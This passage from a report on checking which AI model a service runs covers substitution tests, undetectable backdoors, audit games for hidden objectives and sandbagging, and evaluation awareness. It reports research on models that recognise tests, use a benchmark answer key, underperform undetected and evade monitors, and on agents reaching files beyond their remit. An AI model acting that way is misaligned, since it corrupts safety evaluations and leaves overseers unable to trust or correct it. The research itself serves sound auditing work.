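The tester then finds the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words) at which the batch's scores balance out around zero. In theory, about one in 740 answers from the true model would then score above 3. Real hosts change more than the temperature, so Mei and colleagues ran each model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and used the worst of them to set the limit on strange answers. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the limit was seven in 200.

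The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that appeared to be honest. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials with different substitutes and request types, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. The equality test and the rank-based test never detected it with the same number of requests and allowance for honest settings.

The test still missed some closely related models. The hardest to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model. The test detected 10% substitution in long answers 69% of the time when one company served Qwen3.6-27B. It detected the same substitute at most 7% of the time when the answers came from the developer's own platform, even if the substitute produced a quarter of 400 answers.

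The results also depend heavily on which settings are listed as legitimate. Alibaba's own service discourages Qwen3.8-27B from reusing words, a setting that Mei and colleagues discovered in an earlier study. When they left such settings off the list, the test flagged Alibaba's endpoint 26.9% of the time. Another host discloses that it adds a system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

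### No honest provider accused

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) turned this problem into a formal requirement. Its method tests coding agents, which are programs that use a model to read, write and run code. A valid test must flag an honest provider at most 5% of the time in every setting the provider is allowed to use, however many queries the tester sends.

Lu and colleagues applied this standard to six earlier tests, including Model Equality Testing, the rank-based test, knowledge-boundary fingerprints and AgentProv. Each failed for at least one type of authorised change. For example, the equality test and the rank-based test flagged every honest service that had switched off the model's reasoning. The fingerprint test flagged one standard reasoning setting in 67.5% of audits, despite its clean record in the trials by Fang and colleagues.

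More testing can produce more false alarms, as in the example of the harmless change from 10% to 15%. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services against only the default setting, false alarms rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they quadrupled the number of coding tasks. Accepting a wider range of behaviour did not help, because three honest settings changed an agent's behaviour more than three altered versions of the model did. Any limit loose enough to accept the honest services also accepted the altered models.

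CertClaim instead tests whether any authorised setting can explain the evidence. The tester lists the six to nine settings the provider is allowed to use and runs the true model in each. For each setting g, the tester calculates p(g), the chance of seeing evidence at least this unusual if the provider were serving the true model in that setting. The tester flags the service only if p(g) is 5% or less for every setting on the list.

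A single setting must also explain all the evidence. Suppose a compressed model's coding style matches the true model with reasoning off, while its recall of obscure facts matches the true model with reasoning on. It would pass if the audit allowed a different setting to explain each kind of evidence. Lu and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B, served in an authorised setting, went undetected in a third of the audits under that looser rule and in none under the single-setting rule.

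Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim on 18 combinations of models, agent programs and coding tasks. Its false alarm rate was statistically consistent with the 5% limit in all 18, although the measured rate reached 7.1% in one. The best earlier test met the same standard in 12. CertClaim detected almost every substitute except some blends of the coding model Devstral with its predecessor. When a host sent a quarter of its traffic to a cheaper model, CertClaim detected this from a single batch of tasks between 71% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

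The guarantee covers only settings on the list, which the tester compiles from public documents, so an honest provider that adds an unusual system prompt could still set off the test. A provider may also recognise an audit. After seeing ten leaked audits, a simple program picked out at least 99.6% of audits that used invented coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of audits that used real problems from the same software projects as other customers' requests.

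The main tests compare as follows:

| Test | What the tester compares | Reference needed | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Wording of repeated answers | Own copy or a trusted service | Flags honest changes of system prompt |
| Rank-based test | Place of one answer among 101 | Weights | Flags honest changes of system prompt |
| Knowledge-boundary fingerprint | Recall of obscure facts | Official service | Flagged an authorised reasoning setting |
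| AgentProv | Choice among equivalent tools | Own copy or official service | Missed substitution of half the requests |
| API-TAIL | Number of very surprising answers | Weights | Nearly blind to one deployment of the previous release |
| CertClaim | Coding behaviour and recall in each authorised setting | Own copy or official service | Depends on a complete list of settings |

### Why closed models are harder

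Anyone with enough computing power can run an open model, check its hash against a published one, and produce as many reference answers as a test requires. They can then use these answers to test any host, but only within the limits of these methods.

Only the developer and its partners hold copies of a closed model, but outsiders can check a reseller by comparing it with the developer's official service. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's own API and found no difference. This suggests that OpenRouter was passing on what OpenAI served at the time. If OpenAI replaced a model behind both routes at the same time, the comparison would still find no difference.

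A customer who buys directly from the developer can compare the service's answers only with its earlier ones. Suppose a developer evaluates a model on 1 March and releases a model on 10 March, and a tester records its answers on 12 March. If the answers still match in June, the service probably behaves as it did on 12 March, but the tester cannot tell from the match whether the released model was the one evaluated on 1 March.

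Earlier answers are more useful for detecting silent updates, because the customer only needs to know that something has changed. The older tests' sensitivity is an advantage here. A test that reacts to a single space in the system prompt might well have detected the instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April, while a test of tool choices might have missed it. However, a regulator about to accuse a company of substitution needs a test that ignores harmless changes.

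Frequent monitoring also produces false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year, even if the model never changes. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the test would miss more small changes.

Developers could make these comparisons easier without releasing their weights. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose putting a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show customers. An auditor draws up a secret list of words for each model, and a small add-on makes the model use the words on its list slightly more often. Later, the auditor can check a published summary using only its text and the secret list. If genuine summaries of a certain length contain 80 listed words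 on average, with a standard deviation of 7, a summary with 52 would be four standard deviations too low.

The developer has to cooperate at the start and keep using the add-on whenever the model writes a summary, but does not have to give the auditor access to its servers or logs. The watermark identifies only the model's family and size, so it would not distinguish two snapshots of the same size. It also covers only the summary, so a host could write the summary with the advertised model and the answer with a cheaper one.

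### What the evidence supports

These tests strengthen the case for disclosure because outsiders can use them to partly check a published model name. They also give developers a reason to publish the settings in which hosts may run a model, since most of the false alarms came from settings that honest hosts used but the tester had not allowed for. Such a list would be easy for a developer to publish and would protect honest hosts.

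Outside queries also strengthen the case for confidentiality somewhat, because customers can use them to check a reseller of Claude or GPT against the official service without anyone revealing weights or filters.

No one can link a closed service to the model behind a published safety evaluation unless someone had access to that model at the time. An evaluator such as the UK AI Security Institute could ask a model a private set of questions during pre-release testing and repeat them later through an ordinary account. It would have to record the original answers with the public system's instructions and filters in place, or it might mistake their effects for a new model. This check is a practical reason to give auditors privileged access, and it requires much less of them than a full audit.

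Outside queries are still weak at detecting a substituted model when the host rarely makes the switch, when the two models are closely related, or when the host can recognise a test. Supporters of technical proof can fairly argue that attestation works better in these cases, because it does not depend on differences in behaviour.

For some compressed models, those who would check each use can reasonably reply that a customer may not care about a substitute that behaves the same. But Lu and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3.5-27B from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. On coding tasks, it behaved so much like the original that one batch distinguished it from the original only 22.5% of the time. A company that tested only its own coding work could easily miss such a substitute and learn of the difference when someone misused it.

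Researchers still disagree about how well each test works, partly because the people who design a test usually also choose the trials. Wang and colleagues found one false alarm in 15 trials of AgentProv with changed system prompts, while Lu and colleagues found that their own version of it exceeded the 5% limit in all 18 of their combinations. A blind trial could settle much of this disagreement. Several hosts would serve the true model, the true model with changed settings, or a substitute model on a fixed share of requests, and would deposit a sealed daily record of which they served. Independent teams would submit their verdicts before anyone opened the record. Tests on real resellers cannot provide this evidence, because outsiders cannot confirm what the resellers were running.

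## Can testing reveal a property that stays hidden?

Even if the hospital knows exactly which weights its writing assistant runs, it may want to know whether the model has an unreported harmful behavior, such as leaving out a patient's allergy when a letter has an unusual layout. The obvious way to find out is to send the model many requests and read the answers.

### Rare behaviour

The arithmetic is the same as for spot checks on a host. If a model misbehaves in a share p of requests, the number of random requests that gives a 95% chance of meeting the behaviour at least once is

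n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard in Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester would need about 10,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that rare at least once. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 0.03%, which allows up to 300 failures a day at a million daily requests.

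Testers also have to recognise the behaviour when it appears. If reviewers notice only one case in five, they need about 50,000 requests instead of 10,000. They will also raise false alarms. A behaviour with a rate of 0.03% appears about three times in 10,000 answers. A reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers would flag about 100 of them, and someone would have to investigate each one.

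The upper bound applies only to requests like those in the test, so a test with ten thousand letters in English gives no information about a fault that appears only in Welsh.

Testers do much better if they know which subject to test. Suppose the Fable 5 safeguard had weakened the answers to half of all requests about training language models. A tester who sent five such requests would have had a 97% chance of getting at least one weakened answer, but would still have needed something to compare it with. Even a vague public notice about the subject of a restriction can therefore save testers thousands of queries.

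### A case where queries were enough

Queries alone can work very well on small models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a tendency to underestimate the risk for a particular group of patients. GPT-6 Astra then audited these copies and eight clean models three times each, using only their predictions.

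Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Liu and Yang, who knew the three kinds of flaw, wrote a script to look for them, and it found all 24. But Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model.

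In this experiment, access to the weights hardly helped. When Astra audited two clean neural networks, its description accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it didn't.

These models are much easier to search than a language model. They take 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and return an exact number, so an auditor can change one input and see how the number changes. The groups with underestimated risk also contained between 6% and 13% of patients. A language model, by contrast, accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and the model's answers vary from one run to the next.

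### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some hidden properties can stay undetected through any feasible number of queries. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for backdoors in classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a classifier's decision by slightly altering the input.

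Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly sell applicants advice on which of the last digits of the requested amount to change so that the bank approves the loan. The bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the classifier's accuracy, because ordinary applications almost never contain those changes.

In formal terms, honest training produces a classifier h that labels every input x as +1 or −1. Dishonest training produces a classifier h̃ and a key. With the key, its owner can turn any x into a very similar input x′ for which

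h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h without the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Goldwasser and colleagues have one result for inspectors who can only query a model and another for inspectors who can see inside it. The first assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. Under that assumption, a dishonest trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. Few real inspectors would have the original model, but even one who could query both the original and the altered version could not feasibly find an input on which they differ.

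In the white-box result, the inspector cannot detect the backdoor even with the weights and the training data. This is a much stronger claim, but the proof covers only two simple training methods: random Fourier features and a type of network with one hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers widely believe these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

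The white-box result does not apply to large language models, because they have many layers and developers train them differently from the models it covers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow such backdoors. Their definitions also concern classifiers, while a language model writes text. But whether to refuse a request is a yes-or-no choice, so the black-box result is a good reason to doubt that queries could rule out a deliberate backdoor in how a model makes that choice.

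The theorem concerns what a dishonest trainer could do. It does not show that any developer has done it, or that accidental faults are equally hard to find. It limits only what an inspector can learn from the model and its training data, so a whistleblower or company documents could still reveal a backdoor.

A buyer might be able to prevent or disable a backdoor without detecting it. A trainer could prove that it followed an agreed procedure with random numbers it did not choose. Such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training, and it works only if the buyer can specify the procedure. A company that buys a frontier model is paying for the developer's expertise as well as its computers, so it may not be able to specify the procedure, and Goldwasser and colleagues have no solution for that case. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender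 knows roughly how large the secret changes are. Some of the backdoors can survive further training.

### What audit teams found

Several groups have measured how well auditors find hidden properties. They planted a property in a language model and asked people or AI agents to find it, without telling them what it was.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, while the fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but the comparison involved only one model and one unsuccessful team.

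The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to work out which ones did.

The auditors first spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple programs that check a model's internal numbers for signs of deception. They judged one of the five models correctly. They were at least 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, partly because those models had odd but harmless habits. They recommended only one model for release, and it was one of the two sandbaggers.

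The auditors then had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They got two of the five right. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved an honest model too. This makes it easier to remove sandbagging than to prove that it was there. A developer could therefore train every model this way before testing it for dangerous abilities, without first deciding whether it was sandbagging.

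The auditors scored lower than the three out of five they would have got by judging every model honest. Taylor and colleagues warn that one audit team and ten models, including those from an easier practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. The auditors also ran out of time. Later analysis suggested that training on two more tasks would probably have exposed the other sandbagger and cleared one of the honest models.

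In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used AI auditors, which can repeat an investigation many times. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring one country's interests. The models rarely admitted the behaviour when asked. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the behaviour in each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

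The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. It did best with tools in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts, and one of these tools raised its success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the tested model's internal numbers helped with some models and hurt with others. One meant to make models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, because models began to admit to faults they did not have.

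The agent also had trouble recognising what it found. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

For one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, conversation alone revealed the behaviour in one run out of 16. A tool that sorts the model's internal numbers into recognisable topics raised this to eight, because the agent could see topics such as AI governance and ask about them. Two of the prompt-writing tools raised it to 15, so in this case the quality of the hint mattered more than whether it came from inside the model.

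Hints made less difference in an experiment with a narrower property. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a bias towards one politician in a model. Fixed sets of queries never revealed the bias before the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, and revealed it in at most 17% of attempts afterwards. A check of the training data did pick out planted examples.

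| Experiment | Result with less access | Result with more access |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Queries only: the one team failed | Weights and training data: all three teams succeeded |
| Taylor and colleagues | Queries and probes: 1 of 5 models judged correctly | Training the models as well: 2 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation: 35.5% of runs; best prompting tool: 58.0% | Tools that use internal numbers: all below the best prompting tools |
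| Lamerton and Roger | Fixed queries: 0%, or up to 17% with a strong hint | Training data: planted examples found |
| Liu and Yang (small clinical models) | Queries only: 69 of 72 runs | Not compared for planted flaws |

These results partly support Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access. Training data helped in both experiments where auditors could examine it. Access to internal numbers helped less than one might expect, mainly because auditors could not reliably interpret them. Their ability to do so could improve quickly, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better. For now, an auditor negotiating with a developer should probably ask for the training data as well as the weights.

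Testing can also produce false alarms. An agent allowed ten guesses can be wrong about nine and still count as successful. Honest models failed the UK institute's audit, so a regulator would have to check each guess before acting on it.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods rely on a model behaving in a test much as it does in ordinary use. It may not do so if it can distinguish the two, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. The safety concern is whether signs of a test change the model's behaviour, and the term does not imply consciousness.

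Current models can often spot a test when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, which means that, given a random test and a random real conversation, it rates the test as more test-like 89% of the time. Within each closed model family, the newest model did best.

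The researchers told the models to look for tests, so the scores measure how well models can recognize a test when prompted. A model might never consider the question unprompted. The scores also depend on the choice of real conversations, since models found those written by Claude more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the benchmarks measured.

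There is evidence that models notice unprompted that they are being tested and act on that knowledge. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic published in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark for difficult web research, when it inferred from their form that it was probably taking a benchmark. It identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it, so its score was a poor measure of its ability to do research.

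Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark, 16% of a test for destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

It takes an experiment to show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. After this training, the models took fewer covert actions but were also more aware of their situation. They took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when the researchers introduced it. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

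Training can greatly increase how often a model mentions being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite work showing that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed after training meant only to improve its capabilities. Developers may therefore produce this behaviour without intending to.

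### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers have been fairly open about the problem. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized". It found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and reported "some concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in its tests of Claude Opus 4.8. In one alignment evaluation, Opus 4.7 said in roughly 9% of transcripts that it might be in a test.

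Counting such remarks can badly understate how often a model recognizes a possible test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model mentioned a possible test in 1.1% of conversation turns. In another 6.5%, its internal numbers suggested recognition but its text did not mention it, and 9.4% were unclear. Someone reading only the text would have missed most of the recognition that Anthropic detected.

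OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it stays closer to what people have authorised. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Such an absence is best weighed together with the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

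OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This result doesn't show whether Astra tends to do so without instruction.

### Why an honest developer may not know

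A developer can run its tests carefully, publish every result and still be wrong about how its model behaves in use. Suppose 10,000 safety tests find no failure, but the model recognises 90% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 1,000 tests provide evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, or from 300 to 3,000 failures per million requests. If the model recognises every test, the results set no upper bound on failures in ordinary use.

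Averaging more results does not help. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One always behaves safely in tests and never in ordinary use, while the other behaves safely half the time in both. If an evaluator mixes equal numbers of test-like and realistic tasks and publishes only the average, both models score 50%. They propose that auditors measure the difference directly:

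ED = P_T − P_D.

P_T is how often a behaviour occurs under test-like conditions, and P_D is how often it occurs under conditions close to ordinary use. In their example, a model deceives its users in 5% of tests, which meets a safety limit of 10%. If the test conditions suppress deception by 20 percentage points, the true rate is 25%, which is above the limit. Tests can also overstate the rate, because a model may behave worse in a simulation when it recognises that its actions have no real consequences.

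This weakens every remedy that relies on the developer's test results. If the results are wrong, publishing them spreads the error, and an auditor who repeats the same tests will probably get the same wrong answer. Attestation would still prove that the hospital is running the model that passed, even though the test was misleading.

Buyers who check each use have an advantage over developers because they can test the model on real cases. A clinic that replays its past consultations through the normal connection gives the model few clues that it is being tested. But the clinic has only 100 cases, while a developer can run tens of thousands of more artificial ones. If clinics pooled their cases, a trusted auditor could run many realistic tests.

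Developers can also monitor models in real use, as OpenAI does by checking Astra for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools. This avoids the need for a realistic test, but a monitor catches only misbehaviour it can recognise, and outsiders cannot see the records.

### Are real hidden properties easier to find?

One objection to these experiments is that researchers made the planted properties unusually hard to find. A model with an accidental fault hasn't been trained to hide it. Many AuditBench models readily disclosed their behaviour until Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. In the UK institute's practice round, which used simpler models, reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked, although one sandbagging model went undetected. Taylor and colleagues accept that models built to fool an auditor may be harder to catch than accidental sandbaggers, whose written reasoning might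 reveal their plan.

Some real cases fit this reply. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face left tens of thousands of readable messages. Users of Claude Code noticed that it had become forgetful, although Anthropic took about two weeks to fix the bug that caused this.

However, planted properties can also be unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, while a fault that develops over the whole of training may be more spread out. A real sandbagger could also adapt to an auditor's methods, which the UK institute's models did not do. Known cases are a biased sample because they include only the properties that someone found.

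Even a property that is easy to recognise can stay hidden if nobody checks where it appears. OpenAI, for example, took weeks to learn that its agent had opened Australian Medicare files. A buyer cannot see the developer's logs, so if such a property appears only once in 100,000 requests, it is about as hard for the buyer to find as a subtle one.

Auditors could settle much of this dispute by testing themselves on real faults. When a developer discovered a serious hidden fault in a deployed system, it would keep an exact copy of the affected version, including its instructions and filters. Auditors who had not heard of the fault would examine that copy alongside unaffected versions. Some auditors could only query the versions, some could also inspect the weights, and some would have the training data and logs as well. A referee would count the faults they found and their false alarms.

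This would take many cases. In AuditBench, the success rate was 35.5% for conversation and 58.0% for the best prompting tool. Detecting a difference that large would take about 75 independent audits with each kind of access, at the usual 5% error rate and 80% power. METR had documented 44 incidents by the time of the Hugging Face investigation, and some may not be suitable. Developers would also have to keep faulty versions they would probably prefer to delete.

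Such a study could still include only faults that someone had already discovered. To learn about undiscovered faults, auditors would have to record their findings on new models under seal before release. A year later, investigators could compare those records with the faults known by then, and check whether the auditors had found any that had not emerged in ordinary use.

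## Can a buyer find out which model is inside a product?

The auditors in those experiments could examine the model directly. The hospital may not know which model its writing assistant uses, because the integrator may never have named it. In that case, if researchers announce that a certain open model tends to leave out allergies, the hospital cannot tell whether the warning applies to its own letters.

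### Composer 2

Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor and is often called Cursor itself, released the model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Composer 2 cost a tenth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor reported that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on the company's own programming benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 58.2. Cursor attributed the improvement over its previous model partly to continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further, but did not say which model it had started from.

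Financial Express reports that within hours, a developer called Fynn found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in replies from Cursor's API. Kimi K2.5 is an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in January, and "rl" commonly stands for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The Decoder instead credits the discovery to Moonshot's own staff, who had examined the model.

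Cursor confirmed the connection by 21 March. Lee Robinson, who runs its developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model. He had earlier told Bloomberg that Cursor trained Composer 2 only on code. Because Kimi K2.5 is a general-purpose model, that could be true only of Cursor's own share of the training.

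Moonshot said it was proud of the result and that Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Moonshot's statement doesn't show whether the arrangement required Cursor to name Kimi in public, and the arrangement itself didn't inform Cursor's customers that they were using Kimi.

Robinson's "quarter" refers to the computing used in training, not the share of Composer 2's behaviour that comes from Kimi. Cursor started from Kimi's finished weights and adjusted them. Some of Kimi's behaviours may have disappeared in the process while others survived unchanged, and the amount of computing cannot show which.

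Fynn was also lucky, because Cursor could have changed the identifier to "composer-2" before the release. Its customers would then have had to work out the base model from its behaviour. Most buyers see even less than Fynn did. A clinic that uses a note-writing product, for example, sees the finished note but not the API reply behind it.

### Airbnb and DoorDash

Airbnb itself disclosed that it uses a Chinese model. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company preferred Alibaba's Qwen to ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) also lists the legal software company Harvey and the search company Perplexity among American users of Chinese models.

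The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese AI models by Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash on 20 November. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the companies told the committees. Airbnb said it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

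DoorDash said it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but DoorDash could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

The committees found that Chinese models are widely used in the American economy, but much of this use is hard to track. Spending is a particularly poor measure of it. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, because anyone can download open weights and run them. Airbnb's assistant alone handles about 29 million exchanges a year, and none of them show up in a Chinese company's sales.

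Spending figures understate the use of cheaper models even when companies pay for them. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). If a company split its tokens evenly between an American model and a Chinese one at a thirtieth of the price, the Chinese model would account for only about 3% of its spending.

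Other measures have different faults. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. But OpenRouter has no record of companies that run models on their own servers. Chinese models also made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. Download counts are a poor measure of use, however, because a model downloaded once can serve millions of customers, and a test script may download the same model every night.

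The committees learned most of this by asking. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection into a Governance Test* describes their letter to DoorDash, which requested seven categories of documents, including a list of every Chinese model the company had evaluated or used since January 2025. The letter was not a subpoena, so DoorDash was free to refuse. A hospital sending the same letter to its supplier would have much less influence.

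### What a base model passes on

When a company fine-tunes an open model, it adjusts the model's weights to improve performance on new examples. Behaviour that those examples don't cover will probably change little. The company can therefore pass on faults it has never noticed, along with the original model's political slant, refusals and possibly a deliberate backdoor, since some backdoors can survive further training.

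Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes a China Media Project report on a local-language chatbot in Uganda, which its makers built by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-3. The chatbot repeated the Chinese government's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The answers about China probably came from Qwen. The softened criticism of Uganda's government might have come from a general tendency in Qwen to defer to governments, or from the new Ugandan training text. To find out, someone would have to put the same questions to the original Qwen-3 and to another model trained on the same Ugandan text.

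Modifying a model can remove most of its refusals while leaving most of its other behavior unchanged. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites an assessment of the newest open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The original model refused roughly 95% of harmful requests, while a version modified for an estimated $4,400 refused between 3% and 6%. A buyer who learns which base model a product uses therefore can't tell from the name whether its safeguards are intact.

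These two cases suggest that further training can easily remove a property when that is the goal, but may otherwise leave it intact. They are weak evidence about a model like Composer 2, whose makers say they used three times as much computing power on further training as went into the base model. They aren't enough to predict how much of Kimi's behaviour remains.

A buyer might also inherit a model's weak resistance to attack. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those based on American models to follow malicious instructions. Such instructions might arrive in an email or web page that the agent reads. The ratio does not show how common the failure is, since 12 times could mean 1.2% against 0.1% or 60% against 5%. An integrator can reduce the danger by limiting what the agent can do.

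A base model's commercial terms also affect the products built on it. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China warn that new licences for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A company could lose the right to use newer versions of its product's base model, and its customers might not know why the product had stopped improving.

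The same applies to models from outside China. If a note-writing product used Claude Fable 5, it would inherit the refusals Anthropic built into the model, and the integrator would decide whether to explain them to the doctor.

### How much harm the investigation found

Uren supports the committees' call for better American open models but finds their account of the risks "a bit handwavy". The committees warn that ordinary evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models, and he replies that the same is surely true of any AI system. Yeni Şafak reports that the investigation did not establish that these models had caused a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information at any of the three companies.

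DoorDash also seems to have been careful. It told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and uses several overlapping safeguards. It accepts only secure file formats, since some others can carry hidden programs that run when someone opens the file. It also checks each file's hash. A match shows that nobody altered the file after its publisher computed the hash, but a model with a backdoor from its original training would still pass.

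The concern about data flowing to China applies less to these companies than to people who use a Chinese app. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees themselves accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces this risk.

The committees do give one specific example of a fault that ordinary tests could miss. They cite a finding that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company testing a programming tool on its own routine tasks would probably never mention such a topic, so it would see only the more secure code. If it knew the base model, it could look up the finding and add a few such requests to its tests. Models from anywhere can have hidden faults, as Uren says, but researchers publish their findings under a model's name, so a buyer who doesn't know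 the name cannot use them.

### Tracing a base model

The substitution tests described earlier check whether two models are the same. Composer 2 would correctly fail such a comparison with Kimi K2.5, because Cursor changed Kimi K2.5 to make it. Tracing a base model requires testing whether two different models are related.

One clue is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. A company that fine-tunes a model usually keeps the original tokenizer, because each token has its own weights and a new tokenizer would force the model to relearn them. An outsider can sometimes identify the tokenizer by sending odd strings of text and comparing the token counts that the API reports with those from each open tokenizer. Hidden instructions from the integrator add the same number of tokens to every request, so the outsider can remove their effect by subtracting one request's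 count from another's.

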